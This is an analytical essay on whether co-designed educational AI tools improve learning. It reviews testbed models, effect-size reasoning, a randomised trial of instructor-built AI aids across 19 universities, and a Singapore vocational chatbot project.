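# Do co-design testbeds make educational AI serve learners' interests?

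## What a co-design testbed is and how to tell whether learners gain

Educational technology, or EdTech, is the software, devices and services that schools, colleges and universities use for teaching and administration. A growing share of it, including tutoring chatbots, marking assistants and lesson planners, runs on generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT that writes text on request. Schools have taken up these tools faster than researchers have tested them. *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* (Alicea and McCormick, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of teachers use AI in their work and that one in five classroom EdTech products has any evidence that it can improve teaching and learning.

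A testbed is a standing arrangement in which schools, researchers and developers try out tools in real classrooms. In many testbeds, teachers and sometimes pupils also help design the tools, a practice called co-design or co-creation. The governments, charities and companies that run such programmes say that co-design makes educational AI serve learners. It may, but it may also mainly produce tools that people like, use and trust, with little effect on learning.

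### Testbeds, living labs and co-design

In England the main reference is the Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025), a scoping report by the Open Innovation Team, a research unit inside government. The team treats a testbed as infrastructure for individual studies. Several studies with different questions and methods may run inside it at once, and the testbed usually outlasts them. A head teacher who hears that a tool "went through a testbed" therefore learns very little unless she also knows what kind of study took place there.

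A living lab is a testbed in which users help to develop the tool in its everyday setting, over several rounds. The European Network of Living Labs (ENoLL) describes living labs as "user-centred, open innovation ecosystems" in *Living Labs*, but Westerlund et al. (2018) note that the field has no commonly accepted definition. At EDUlabs, run from Tallinn University in Estonia, for example, researchers and teachers first design a study together. Teachers then bring their classes to the university for a day to try the new method. After that, they join a training course of six to twelve months, rework the lesson plans, materials and tests, and use them with their own pupils. One EDUlabs project, in which children use robots to picture mathematical ideas, reached more than 2,000 pupils in 15 per cent of Estonia's schools in 2018–19. A sandbox is a short, bounded trial on a smaller scale, in which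 developers change a prototype as its users respond.

Co-design can happen in any of these. *Co-designing Large Language Model Tools for Project-Based Learning with K12 Educators* (2025) gives a typical account of the practice and its benefits. It describes teachers, researchers and developers jointly designing, prototyping and evaluating a tool, and lists as benefits more efficient development, a stronger sense of ownership among teachers, higher adoption and longer use. These benefits all concern the teachers or the tool's development and use, and the list does not include pupils' learning.

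There is still a reasonable argument that co-design should improve learning. Developers seldom know where thirteen-year-olds get stuck on fractions or how long a school's laptops take to start. A tool's effect also depends on the lesson around it. In *EdTech Testbeds*, a 2019 report for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Batty et al. advise testbeds to test the teaching method and the way a school introduces a tool, as well as the tool itself. Teachers are the obvious people to design the first two.

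### Four models, and what each can show

Batty et al. looked at testbeds around the world and sorted them into four models, which the Open Innovation Team used in its own report. A programme can combine them.

| Model | What happens | Stage of the tool | Usual output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design | Teachers and learners work with companies on needs and prototypes | Early | Design briefs, prototypes, case studies | MindCET, Israel |
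| Test and learn | Schools try a tool quickly so that its maker can improve it | Middle | Short pilot reports, staff surveys | iZone, New York |
| Evidence hub | Researchers run formal trials and publish the results | Mature | Trial reports, summaries of many trials | Education Endowment Foundation, England |
| EdTech network | Schools and developers share experience | Any | Guides, webinars | League of Innovative Schools, United States |

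The Open Innovation Team says that co-design projects are "limited in generating generalisable impact evidence". Few people take part, and what suits them may not suit other schools. The team also rates how well each model meets a list of goals. Co-design gets a "Yes" for helping to make better products, because early input shapes the design, but only "Limited" for evidence of impact. These ratings are consistent only if "better" means something other than "shown to teach more", such as easier to use or closer to the lesson. That may be all one can ask of early prototypes, but it is a weaker claim than programmes make in public.

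The team credits the test-and-learn model with evidence of impact, which is, if anything, too generous. Its own evaluation chapter says the model relies on pilots in about 25 schools with no comparison group, and concedes that nobody could safely attribute a change to the tool. New York's iZone shows what such pilots collect. Teams of four to six teachers tried a product for twelve weeks, and researchers could draw on grades, teacher-made tests, classroom observation, surveys and focus groups. Without a comparison group, though, any improvement in grades might only reflect twelve weeks of ordinary schooling. Batty et al. say that EDUlabs, a living lab, exists to make an innovation work better and does not provide decision-makers with a verdict on whether it works.

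### What is good for a learner

Learners' interests are what is good for learners, which can differ from what they ask for, enjoy or use most. These interests include lasting knowledge and skill, agency (being able to direct and judge one's own work), wellbeing, privacy, and time.

Learners' interests can conflict with each other. In November 2026, the Stanford researchers Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the strongest trials of generative AI in education, including an experiment by Barcaui with 85 Brazilian business students. Students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it, against 5.8 for those with ordinary study materials, but they scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Whether they were worse off overall depends on what else they did with the 2.6 hours and whether they would ever need the material again. Protecting privacy can similarly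 conflict with improving a tool, because the logs developers use to improve it are also records of children's work.

Trials have measured knowledge and skill far more often than anything else on the list. Of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues accept as strong, 11 looked at social or emotional outcomes, such as motivation, resilience or loneliness. Their outcome categories do not include privacy. Trials occasionally record time as a by-product, and they measure agency mostly through survey answers about feeling independent. Most follow-up tests come within a week or so, which is a short time to call a gain lasting, and the reviewers conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains.

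A finding of no learning gain leaves some of learners' interests unexamined. A tool that teaches no better than a textbook but makes pupils less anxious benefits them. Still, learning is the main purpose of schools and what most developers of these tools promise, so it is the fair place to start.

### The chain from involvement to learning

For a testbed to help learners by involving teachers, three things have to happen. The teachers' involvement has to change the design, the new design has to change how pupils or teachers use the tool, and that change in use has to improve what pupils know or can do, as measured by an unaided test (one they take without the tool).

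Any link can fail. Developers may consult teachers only after settling everything that matters, which critics call participation-washing. Teachers may win real changes, such as a clearer dashboard, that make no difference to what pupils do. Or pupils may use the tool differently without learning more. Walker and colleagues report that Lim and colleagues found this last result in a trial with 874 American teachers on an online homework platform. Some teachers received AI summaries of how their classes were doing, with suggestions about what to review. Their pupils started and finished more assignments, but their scores did not improve.

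The usual measures of success sit at different points on this chain, nearly all of them before its end:

- Adoption, whether a school takes a tool up and keeps it, comes at the start of the second link. Without it nothing further can happen.
- Engagement, such as minutes or logins, measures use itself. The Open Innovation Team suggests attendance as a possible proxy for engagement, which makes it a stand-in for a stand-in.
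- Satisfaction is an opinion about use. It can affect how long people go on using a tool, but it is no measure of what the use achieved.
- Workload lies on a side branch. Saving teachers' time helps pupils only if the time goes into something that helps pupils and the work that AI took over doesn't get worse.

That last condition can fail too. Roy and colleagues found that science teachers in England who prepared lessons with ChatGPT saved about 25 minutes a week with no detectable loss of quality. But when Sungu and colleagues gave a general AI assistant to teachers in Türkiye for a semester, the pupils' motivation and confidence fell. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. The Open Innovation Team still suggested that the first studies in England's testbed look only at workload, because a change in learning is hard to detect in six to twelve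 weeks.

The Open Innovation Team recommends setting a pilot's success criteria in advance, and gives as examples a minimum level of usage, positive engagement from teachers and a measurable shift in perceived workload. This is good advice, but a tool could meet all three of these criteria while its pupils learned nothing.

Alicea and McCormick would defend the order of work, if not those particular criteria. They argue that randomised trials assume a stable product, while an AI tool may change within a month. They want evidence in stages: check first whether the tool changes the behaviour it is supposed to change, fix it if not, and run large trials once it is stable. Testing the chain link by link is a sensible way to avoid wasting a trial on a tool nobody opens, but the risk is stopping after the early stages. Speed also doesn't dictate the choice of measure, since a quick experiment between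 two versions of a chatbot can end in a ten-minute unaided quiz as easily as in a count of clicks.

### Trials, comparisons and effect sizes

To show that a tool caused a gain, researchers need to estimate how pupils would have done without it. A randomised trial assigns the tool at random to pupils, classes or schools, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. This matters especially for co-design, because schools that volunteer are likely to be keen, and their pupils might have done well with any tool or none. A fair test also needs classes whose teachers did not help build the tool, or the result will partly reflect the builders' enthusiasm.

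Such trials are expensive. The Open Innovation Team's rule of thumb is 50 to 70 schools or colleges for each group, and it estimates that a trial of a single tool would cost £1 million. Giving the tool to only some classes in a school is cheaper, but the other classes may start using it too, which hides part of its effect.

A quasi-experiment estimates an effect without random assignment, for example by comparing users with similar non-users. Researchers can match schools on size, location or the share of poorer pupils, but not on things nobody recorded, such as a determined head teacher. A well-chosen comparison can reduce this problem. Rismanchian and colleagues used 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less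 time on the word problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by about a quarter relative to graph problems.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of comparison. Gardella and colleagues had 22 student programmers work either with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or with a human partner. About a week later, the students repeated the tasks alone. Copilot improved the assisted work but not the unassisted work. Even a well-run randomised trial would have been misleading about learning if it had stopped after the first session.

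Researchers report results as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. Suppose a class test has an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 15. A tool that adds 4.5 marks has an effect of 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high-school students the same AI tutor for a five-month Python course, but adapted the order of the exercises for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher than the rest on an unaided certification exam, which would move an average student to about the 56th percentile.

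### Choosing a prototype by popularity

Much of a co-design group's work is choosing between ideas. For *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), researchers collected ideas from two teachers and three students for a tool that helps a teacher pair students during a lesson. They then asked 15 teachers and 10 students to rank the ideas by preference in one-hour Zoom sessions. How much does a choice like that improve learning?

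In an invented example, a team has five prototypes whose true effects on unaided learning are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD. If the team knew the true effects and chose the best prototype, its expected gain over the average prototype would be 0.116 SD, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.163 × 0.1 is 0.116.

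The team doesn't know the true effects, only teachers' ratings, which in this example have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. The expected gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation, from 0.116 SD to about 0.035 SD (0.3 × 0.116). That lifts an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

Small trials do no better. Suppose the team runs a separate trial of each prototype and picks the one with the best result:

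| How the team picks one of five | Correlation with true effect | Expected gain over the average prototype |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.3 | 0.035 SD |
| Trials with 20 pupils using each prototype and 20 not | 0.3 | 0.035 SD |
| Trials with 200 pupils using each prototype and 200 not | 0.71 | 0.082 SD |
| Knowing the true effects | 1 | 0.116 SD |

These calculations ignore the similarity between pupils in the same class, which means real trials need more pupils, and the use of a pre-test, which means they need fewer. Choosing by trials with 40 pupils each works about as well as relying on teachers' judgement and costs more, so replacing that judgement with data requires much more data than such trials provide.

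Adding more prototypes increases the gain only slowly. Choosing among a hundred by ratings would yield about 0.075 SD, still less than a perfect choice among five. England plans a similar process. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*, up to 100 rapid evaluations will feed up to 15 randomised trials or other robust studies. The trials can confirm only tools that pass the quick measures.

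The correlation of 0.3 is made up, and real ones surely vary. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used it alone learned least. In a smaller trial by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 American teenagers liked an interactive AI textbook more and also remembered more from it days later. Expert instinct can mislead too. Cao and colleagues compared a chatbot that gave the answer and an explanation at once with one that offered encouragement and hints first. Students felt more encouraged and independent with the hints but scored higher with the immediate answers. I suspect most design panels would have voted for the hints.

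The example leaves out the best argument for involving teachers, which is that they may raise the average effect of all five prototypes before anyone chooses one. A teacher who stops a developer from shipping a chatbot that simply does students' homework could help learners more than any ranking of prototypes. If such advice added 0.1 SD to every prototype, the gain would be nearly three times the 0.035 SD from picking the favourite. Detecting that gain would require more than ratings. Learners who used the tool would have to be compared, on a test taken without it, with learners who used a version built without the teachers.

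### How much strong evidence exists

Two reviews from Stanford University show how thin the evidence is. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (kindergarten to the end of secondary school), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI and schooling and found 20 with strong causal evidence. Some tested tools for teachers and tutors in the United States, but none tested a tool that pupils used in American schools. Students usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

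The November update by Walker and colleagues brings the total to 52 strong studies among 1,686 papers, or about 3 per cent. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) covered the update for the newspaper Education Week. Of the 868 papers new to the collection, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 met the reviewers' standard. Five of these 32 tested tools with pupils in American schools, and most of the others took place in universities. The collection consists mainly of preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

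They find AI more promising when students use it to understand material than when it produces the work for them, though neither use consistently improves learning. They also find that students often report a better experience with AI without learning more, so a testbed that measures only satisfaction can't show whether learners gain.

Judging by the reviews' summaries, none of the 52 studies compared a tool that teachers had helped to design with the same tool built without them. The closest is an experiment in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, in which one of two maths chatbots used guidance from teachers. Evidence on the effect of involvement itself has to come from individual programmes, where one can at least see who took part, what they managed to change and whether anyone tested the learners without the tool.

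## AI aids designed by their own instructors at 19 universities

In most co-design projects, teachers advise and a developer builds the tool. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let university instructors design AI aids for their own classes, then compared students' results on supervised exams taken without AI. Because the instructors wrote the designs themselves, their involvement necessarily shaped the aids, so the trial tests whether those aids improve learning.

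### The set-up

The trial ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, at 17 American universities, the University of Hong Kong and the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad. It covered 42 instructors and 55 classes in applied subjects such as statistics, machine learning, forecasting and supply-chain management. Thirty classes were for undergraduates and 25 for graduate students. Li and colleagues define a class as one instructor teaching one course, and a class-term as one term of a class. Enrolments across all class-terms totalled 7,200.

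Instructors could join only if they had taught the course before, did not yet use AI in it systematically and planned no other big changes. Each then described in a proposal what the AI would do and how it might affect learning, engagement and satisfaction. The proposed use had to go beyond what students were already doing on their own, so a homework assistant built from the course's own materials qualified, but allowing ChatGPT for homework did not. Instructors also chose in advance how to measure the three outcomes, and had to keep those measures the same from term to term.

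The researchers randomized the classes only after this. They grouped classes by subject and level, usually two or three to a group, and within each group randomly assigned some to introduce their aids at once and others to wait a term. Of the 50 classes that entered this way, 29 were assigned to start immediately and 21 to wait. Three more had dropped out before their instructors learned their assignments. Every instructor who had to wait introduced the aid the next time they taught the course.

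Instructors in both groups joined video meetings every two months on writing prompts and setting up AI agents, where two or three of them typically presented their designs. The researchers also ran two workshops for them and supplied demonstration videos, sample instructions for agents, and a tutorial by one of the lead researchers. The tutorial, Bray's *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), contains techniques instructors can copy. In one, a custom chatbot guides students through a problem set, and the students hand in the chat log as homework. The researchers and a team at Google also built Faculty Twin, a platform where instructors could set up agents through a graphical interface.

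### What the instructors built

Li and colleagues sorted the aids in 30 classes into 33 types with seven functions. The average class had aids serving three of those functions.

| Function | Classes (of 30) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Course navigation | 25 | An assistant that answers questions about concepts, deadlines and course rules |
| Socratic coaching | 19 | A Python lab partner that explains errors but does not write graded code |
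| Study tutoring | 18 | A generator of practice exams that puts the tested ideas in new settings |
| Role-play | 8 | A factory owner whose problem students must turn into a mathematical model |
| Simulation | 8 | A negotiation game in which students' own agents bargain with an AI |
| Reflection and relevance | 6 | A career mentor that connects the course to a student's CV |
| AI literacy | 5 | An exercise in finding the mistakes in an AI's work |

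Socratic coaching here means asking questions that lead students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. For one role-play, an instructor set up an agent to play a business owner who wants to make more money but can't say how much profit he makes. Students had to question him about costs and revenues, work out the profit themselves and decide what they were trying to maximise. Another instructor replaced a written case study with an AI version after noticing that students uploaded the document to a chatbot and asked it a few questions. Students told the instructor that the AI version took longer and they liked it better.

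Several instructors kept changing their aids during the term. One rewrote the agent's instructions after most lectures to clear up whatever had confused the class that day. Another wanted students to have probing conversations with the agent but found that most used it to solve quizzes. In about week five, this instructor told the agent never to give quiz answers, and use then fell a little. A third changed the prompt several times but could not stop the chatbot from answering the discussion questions, and dropped it.

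Of 25 instructors interviewed, 13 described uneven use. One found that students ignored a voluntary aid unless using it earned them points. Another saw heavy use of the practice-exam agent but less use than expected on weekly assignments, because students' own AI tools were already good enough.

Students in the delayed classes had no aid from their instructor, but they could still use ChatGPT or anything else on their own. The trial therefore estimates what an instructor's aid adds when students already have chatbots, which is probably a harder test than comparing it with a textbook.

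### How the researchers estimated the effect

Exams in forecasting and health-care management aren't comparable, and with so few classes, chance could easily put the stronger ones in one group. Li and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They collected scores from earlier terms of the same course with the same instructor and measured how much each class's scores had changed.

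In an invented example, a class's average rises from 70 marks in earlier years to 76 in its first term with AI. Over the same period, the average in a class still waiting for its aid rises from 68 to 70. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 6 − 2 = 4 marks, or about 0.27 SD if the standard deviation is 15 marks.

The full model does this for all classes and terms at once:

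zₙₜᵢ = αₙ + γₜ + β₀·AIₙₜ + β₁·PriorAIₙₜ + εₙₜᵢ

Here zₙₜᵢ is the score of student i in class n and term t, after subtracting the class's average over all its terms and dividing by its standard deviation. Before this scaling, the researchers pulled the highest and lowest 3 per cent of scores in towards the rest so that a few extreme marks would not dominate. The term αₙ accounts for constant features of a class, including its instructor, and γₜ accounts for changes that affected everybody in a given term, such as better chatbots. AIₙₜ equals 1 in the first term in which a class has its aid and 0 otherwise, and PriorAIₙₜ equals 1 in any later term. The error term is εₙₜᵢ. The coefficient of interest is β₀, the change in scores in the first term with the aid.

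A class that had to wait counts as untreated in its first term and treated in the next, so it provides data for both groups. The method assumes that all the classes would have changed by about the same amount without the aids, which random assignment makes more plausible. It also assumes that exams did not become systematically easier or harder in the classes with AI.

### Exam scores rose, and nothing else did

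The researchers ran the model on individual students' scores and again on class averages. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are roughly the ranges of true effects compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Measured by | Effect, student scores | Effect, class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Supervised in-person exams | +0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) | +0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) |
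| Engagement | Attendance, participation, homework completion or online activity | −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 SD (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | End-of-term course evaluations | −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 SD (−0.29 to 0.10) |

An effect of 0.26 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The confidence interval runs from almost no movement to a rise to about the 69th percentile. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across randomised trials in schools and an average effect of 0.47 SD for active learning in undergraduate science, where students solve problems in class instead of only listening.

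The estimate from class averages is the safer of the two. For the student-level analysis, instructors had to remove the scores of students in AI classes who did not agree to share them, but could include everyone from the classes without AI. On average, 79 per cent consented. If weaker students were more likely to refuse, the AI classes would look better than they were. Class averages include everyone and give a smaller estimate, which is consistent with this bias but does not prove it.

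### Engagement and satisfaction as proxies

Researchers who tracked only attendance, logins and course ratings would have concluded that these aids achieved nothing. The previous section described the opposite problem, in which pupils liked a chatbot but learned less from it.

The engagement records may not reflect the gain because they cover only part of what students do. Instructors drew them from the classroom or the learning management system, the website that holds a course's materials and assignments. But 25 of the 30 classes had an assistant that could answer questions about deadlines and concepts. Students who ask it have less reason to open the course page, so a successful aid could reduce page views. Six instructors described changes in how students sought human help, and one of them reported far fewer emails and visits to office hours. The records also leave out study at home,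 so they don't show how much extra time the higher scores took, which affects whether the aid was worth having for a student with a job.

The researchers ran a second survey only in the AI classes, and about 2,000 of 4,898 students (41 per cent) answered it. For every student who said the AI aids had worsened their experience, 16 said the aids had improved it. Yet the same classes' ratings in the official course evaluations rose no more than other classes' did. Students may have liked the aids without thinking much better of the course, or those who answered the survey may have been the keener ones. The survey would make excellent marketing material, but it is no better a guide to learning than the course evaluations are.

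Other research supports this. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) pooled studies of courses with many parallel sections and found that students' ratings of their teachers had no relation to how much they learned. In the physics experiment reported in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* compared two economics sections of 29 and 28 students over a semester. The section allowed to use AI was more engaged but did no better on supervised exams, though with so few students the study could have detected only a large difference.

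Li and colleagues' results provide only limited evidence on whether satisfaction is a good proxy for learning. The interval for satisfaction goes up to 0.10 SD and the one for learning goes down to 0.02 SD, so a small rise in both is just possible. The averages also don't show whether the classes with the most satisfied students learned the most. Someone choosing between prototypes needs to know how satisfaction and learning correlate across classes, and 44 class-terms are too few to estimate that usefully.

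### How firm the gain is

The first problem is the small effective sample. The learning analysis includes 4,768 students in the trial terms, but the researchers assigned classes, not individual students. Everyone in a class shares an instructor, an exam and an AI aid, so the effective sample size is closer to 44, the number of class-terms. The class-level estimate is 0.26 SD with a standard error of 0.12, just above the roughly 0.24 needed for statistical significance.

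The gain is probably real but probably smaller than the headline figure. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, which is typical for school trials, a trial this size would produce a significant gain only about one time in nine, and any significant estimate would be more than twice the true effect. Even if the true effect were 0.26 SD, a repeat of the trial would have only slightly better than even odds of a significant result.

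The main learning analysis leaves out 23 of the trial's 67 class-terms. The researchers excluded six because the curriculum or assessments changed a great deal, and four because the instructor changed. They had committed to both rules in their public registration in February 2025, before the data came in. They excluded one more because they had overlooked a separate graduate version of a course and never randomised it.

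The largest excluded group is the ten class-terms, with 869 students, in which students could have used AI during the assessment. The researchers admit they did not register this rule in advance because they had not anticipated the problem. They had a good reason for it, since only an unaided test shows what students have learned, and an honour code does not guarantee that students work unaided. They kept only supervised, in-person exams with verifiable safeguards, taken on paper or on strictly monitored computers. Instructors picked their measures before the draw, so classes are also unlikely to have been removed from one side on purpose.

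Still, a rule adopted during the study gives researchers a choice that registration was supposed to remove, and the interval's lower end is close enough to zero that the choice could matter. If the ten excluded class-terms had shown no effect, adding them in proportion to their students would lower the class-level estimate from 0.26 to about 0.22 SD, and an interval of the same width would extend just below zero. That assumption is pessimistic, and the ten might as easily have shown a gain. But none of Li and colleagues' alternative estimates includes them, so readers can't see what difference they make.

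The other missing pair matters less. Two instructors were randomly assigned to start immediately but never properly delivered their aids. One ran out of time to make the agent accurate enough, and the other did not adequately tell students it existed. The main analysis, an ordinary regression, leaves out their two class-terms, so it estimates the effect of an instructor introducing an aid. A university considering such a programme would want to know the effect of asking instructors to introduce one, failures included. Counting the two as zeros among the 29 classes would lower the average effect from 0.26 to about 0.24 SD.

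To check, the researchers ran two other versions of the model that keep the two classes in. These versions use the lottery result as an instrument, so they rely only on the differences in AI use that the lottery created, then scale up the estimate to allow for the classes that did not follow their assignment. With two ways of calculating confidence intervals, and with both student scores and class averages, there are twelve sets of results, which Li and colleagues describe as similar. The twelve include the version they had registered in detail. They did not register the simpler regression behind their headline figures, though it differs from the registered versions mainly in how it treats the two classes.

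### Exams that the instructors chose

Each instructor picked the measure of learning for their own class before the draw, so no one could choose a flattering one afterwards. They had to use the same measure each term, which makes the comparison with earlier years meaningful. Neither safeguard covers the content of a particular exam, so an instructor who has spent a summer building a practice-exam generator may unintentionally set questions that resemble its output. Li and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the people setting or marking the exams from knowing whether the class had AI.

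In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analyzed 54 results from 32 education trials. Effects were 0.14 SD larger on tests the researchers had made for the study than on tests from elsewhere, which gives an idea of how much this kind of closeness can add. Subtracting 0.14 from the trial's 0.26 would leave 0.12 SD.

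That discount is probably too harsh here. The exams were part of courses that existed before the trial, so they weren't designed to make the aids look good. They also measure what the course is meant to teach, so a student who does better on them appears to have learned more of it. In widely taught subjects like introductory statistics, a few common questions written and marked by someone outside the class would have been a fairer test. A second exam some months later would help show whether the gain lasts, since the trial's exams came at the end of the courses and several instructors reported that use of the aids peaked around deadlines and exams.

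The people who chose the exams also had a larger stake in the outcome than ordinary teachers. Leaders at each university recruited instructors from among their colleagues, and according to the paper's statement of contributions, 39 of its 52 authors designed aids. Two of them, Van den Steen and Wu, belong to the five-person team that led the study. *U-M GPT's Maizey Tool Guides Students to Success*, an article from the University of Michigan's Ross business school, describes how Li and Wu had earlier turned to AI to relieve overcrowded office hours in a course of 600 students.

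Volunteering does not by itself distort the comparison, since the instructors whose classes waited had volunteered too. But the result describes only professors in quantitative subjects who were willing to write agent instructions and attend workshops on them. Students may fare differently with, for example, a history lecturer who was required to build a chatbot. The effect of reusing an aid is also uncertain, because only three class-terms in the analysis came from a second or third use.

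### What instructors know that central designers may not

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to instructors designing their own aids. Other studies gave every class the same tool and sometimes found harm. Li and colleagues argue that the instructors in their study could draw on what they knew about their own students, an argument that predates AI.

It comes from research on how organisations improve. Frontline workers see small failures every day that reach managers only in summaries. *Crowdfunding the Front Lines* (Keppler, Li and Wu, 2022) cites hospital research in which staff pointed to missing or broken equipment and poor facilities, problems that national patient-safety initiatives had not listed among their priorities. Two of the three authors later led the AI trial. The paper's own evidence comes from DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom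 items. It compares Pennsylvania schools over six school years and uses surprise events, in which a donor paid for every open request, to separate the effect of the money from the kind of school that asks for it. In a school that had never had a project funded, a first project worth about $400 raised the share of students reaching at least the basic level by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points in most subjects. There was no significant effect on maths in primary and middle schools. Low-income schools accounted for most of the gains.

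Instructors in the AI trial gave examples of what they know about their own courses and students. One teaches reliability calculations, such as how long a satellite will keep working, using the average time between failures. Students who looked the topic up with ChatGPT got confused because it wrote the formula with the frequency of failures, which is equivalent but looks different. The instructor gave the course's agent summaries of past lectures so that it would explain things the way the class had heard them. A company designing for thousands of courses would probably not learn about the satellite formula. Another instructor worried that a chatbot would use symbols the course did not use, and wrote two to three pages of instructions to prevent it. Several said that students were too shy or embarrassed to ask a person certain questions.

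However, classroom experience may show instructors where students get stuck without showing them what will help. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. Li and colleagues think this protected learning, and it may have. But *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial with 334 university students preparing for an exam, in which students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than students who had to read by themselves first.

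### The comparison the trial did not make

The trial compares classes whose instructors had introduced their own AI aids with classes whose instructors had not yet done so. No group used a centrally designed aid, so the claim that instructors design better aids rests on comparing this trial's result with those of other trials. Li and colleagues call their reliance on front-line instructors the "key differentiator", but the other trials also had different students, subjects, AI models and tests.

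The contrast is also less clear than it looks. One of the studies with poor results, the Turkish maths trial, included a chatbot that drew on teachers' guidance. In another, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), instructors chose the tutor's materials and could change how it taught. Some tools that instructors did not design have done well. Fischer and colleagues' tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who learned a new topic with access to AI scored 0.25 SD higher than those without, and the gain persisted a week later. Both figures are close to 0.26. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) also report success with a tutor based on research about teaching.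 These experiments were shorter than a semester, so they don't refute Li and colleagues, but they make it hard to argue that central or researcher-led design generally fails.

The instructors also shared a platform, a tutorial and a stock of sample instructions, and they watched each other's presentations. One described a Socratic exam tutor as "pretty typical for folks in our consortium". Another adapted a role-play from an existing example. Of the 30 classes, 25 had a course-navigation assistant and 19 had a Socratic coach, so much of the design was shared. Any benefit might come from that shared design plus each course's materials, which a university could supply centrally through a tool that accepts uploaded lecture notes. Or it might come from the extra attention that any instructor gives a course while rebuilding part of it. The DonorsChoose evidence is similarly uncertain, because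 the teachers there received money as well as a say in how to spend it, and no other schools were given the same $400 for a head teacher to spend.

Adding a third group would separate these explanations. Some classes would get their own instructor's aid, some a standard aid loaded with the same course materials, and some no aid until the following term. If the first two groups did equally well, the instructor's knowledge would matter mainly through the materials, which are easy to share. A simpler design would swap aids between two instructors of the same course. Either design would need many more than 44 class-terms, because the difference between two helpful aids is probably smaller than the difference between an aid and none. Li and colleagues say the trial is too small to tell which kinds of aid worked best.

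### What students contributed

Instructors designed these aids, and wrote the proposals for them before term began. Students influenced the aids through use and feedback. Some instructors read chat logs to find out where students were getting stuck, and one let students cut parts of a conversation before handing it in. Students said in an end-of-course survey what they liked and what they would change, so their answers could help the next class.

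Of the 1,414 students who said something specific about what they liked, 49 per cent mentioned practice and exam preparation, and 23 per cent mentioned content tailored to the course. Only 2 per cent mentioned critical thinking, although nearly half of the instructors had named guided reasoning, critical thinking or AI literacy as an aim. The 1,157 students who suggested changes most often asked instructors to make the AI a more regular part of the course and to provide harder and more varied practice questions. About 9 per cent of them wanted less AI, and 3 per cent wanted to keep more human support, including one who found it strange to study with an AI instead of forming a study group.

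Students asked for harder questions, and here what they wanted seems to be in their interest. The request also suggests a partial explanation for the exam results, since students may have practised more, and on questions similar to those on the exam. Instructors can write such questions because they know what the exam will look like. The trial can't show whether practice was the cause, because a typical class had three kinds of aid at once and the researchers didn't separate the scores of students who used the practice tools heavily from the scores of those who tried them once.

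## A chatbot designed with vocational lecturers in Singapore

*From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) describes how the researchers built the chatbot StudyBuddy with lecturers at a vocational institute in Singapore to help students revise for exams. The lecturers who helped design it were pleased, but the exam results show no clear gain. This is roughly the opposite of the 19-university trial, in which students scored higher on exams but rated their courses no better.

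### From interviews to a chatbot

The researchers began by surveying and interviewing 20 lecturers. The lecturers described students who crammed in the last week and could memorise material but not apply it. Weaker students struggled most with short-answer questions, which require reasoning and enough English to explain it. Students also repeatedly asked the same basic questions, often when no lecturer was available.

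Groups of four to six lecturers then met for workshops of about 90 minutes. They wrote a problem statement, proposed solutions and scored the main ideas out of five on feasibility, impact, value to users and fit with their values. A chatbot got 18 points out of 20, a mobile app with practice questions 14, and an improved version of the college's learning website 11. The lecturers gave the chatbot full marks for impact before anyone had tried even a paper prototype.

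Yunus and colleagues write that they did not presume what form the tool would take. But the guide for their interviews before the workshops included a question about what a "study companion" available around the clock should be able to do. The lecturers might well have chosen a chatbot anyway, but the researchers had already described one to them.

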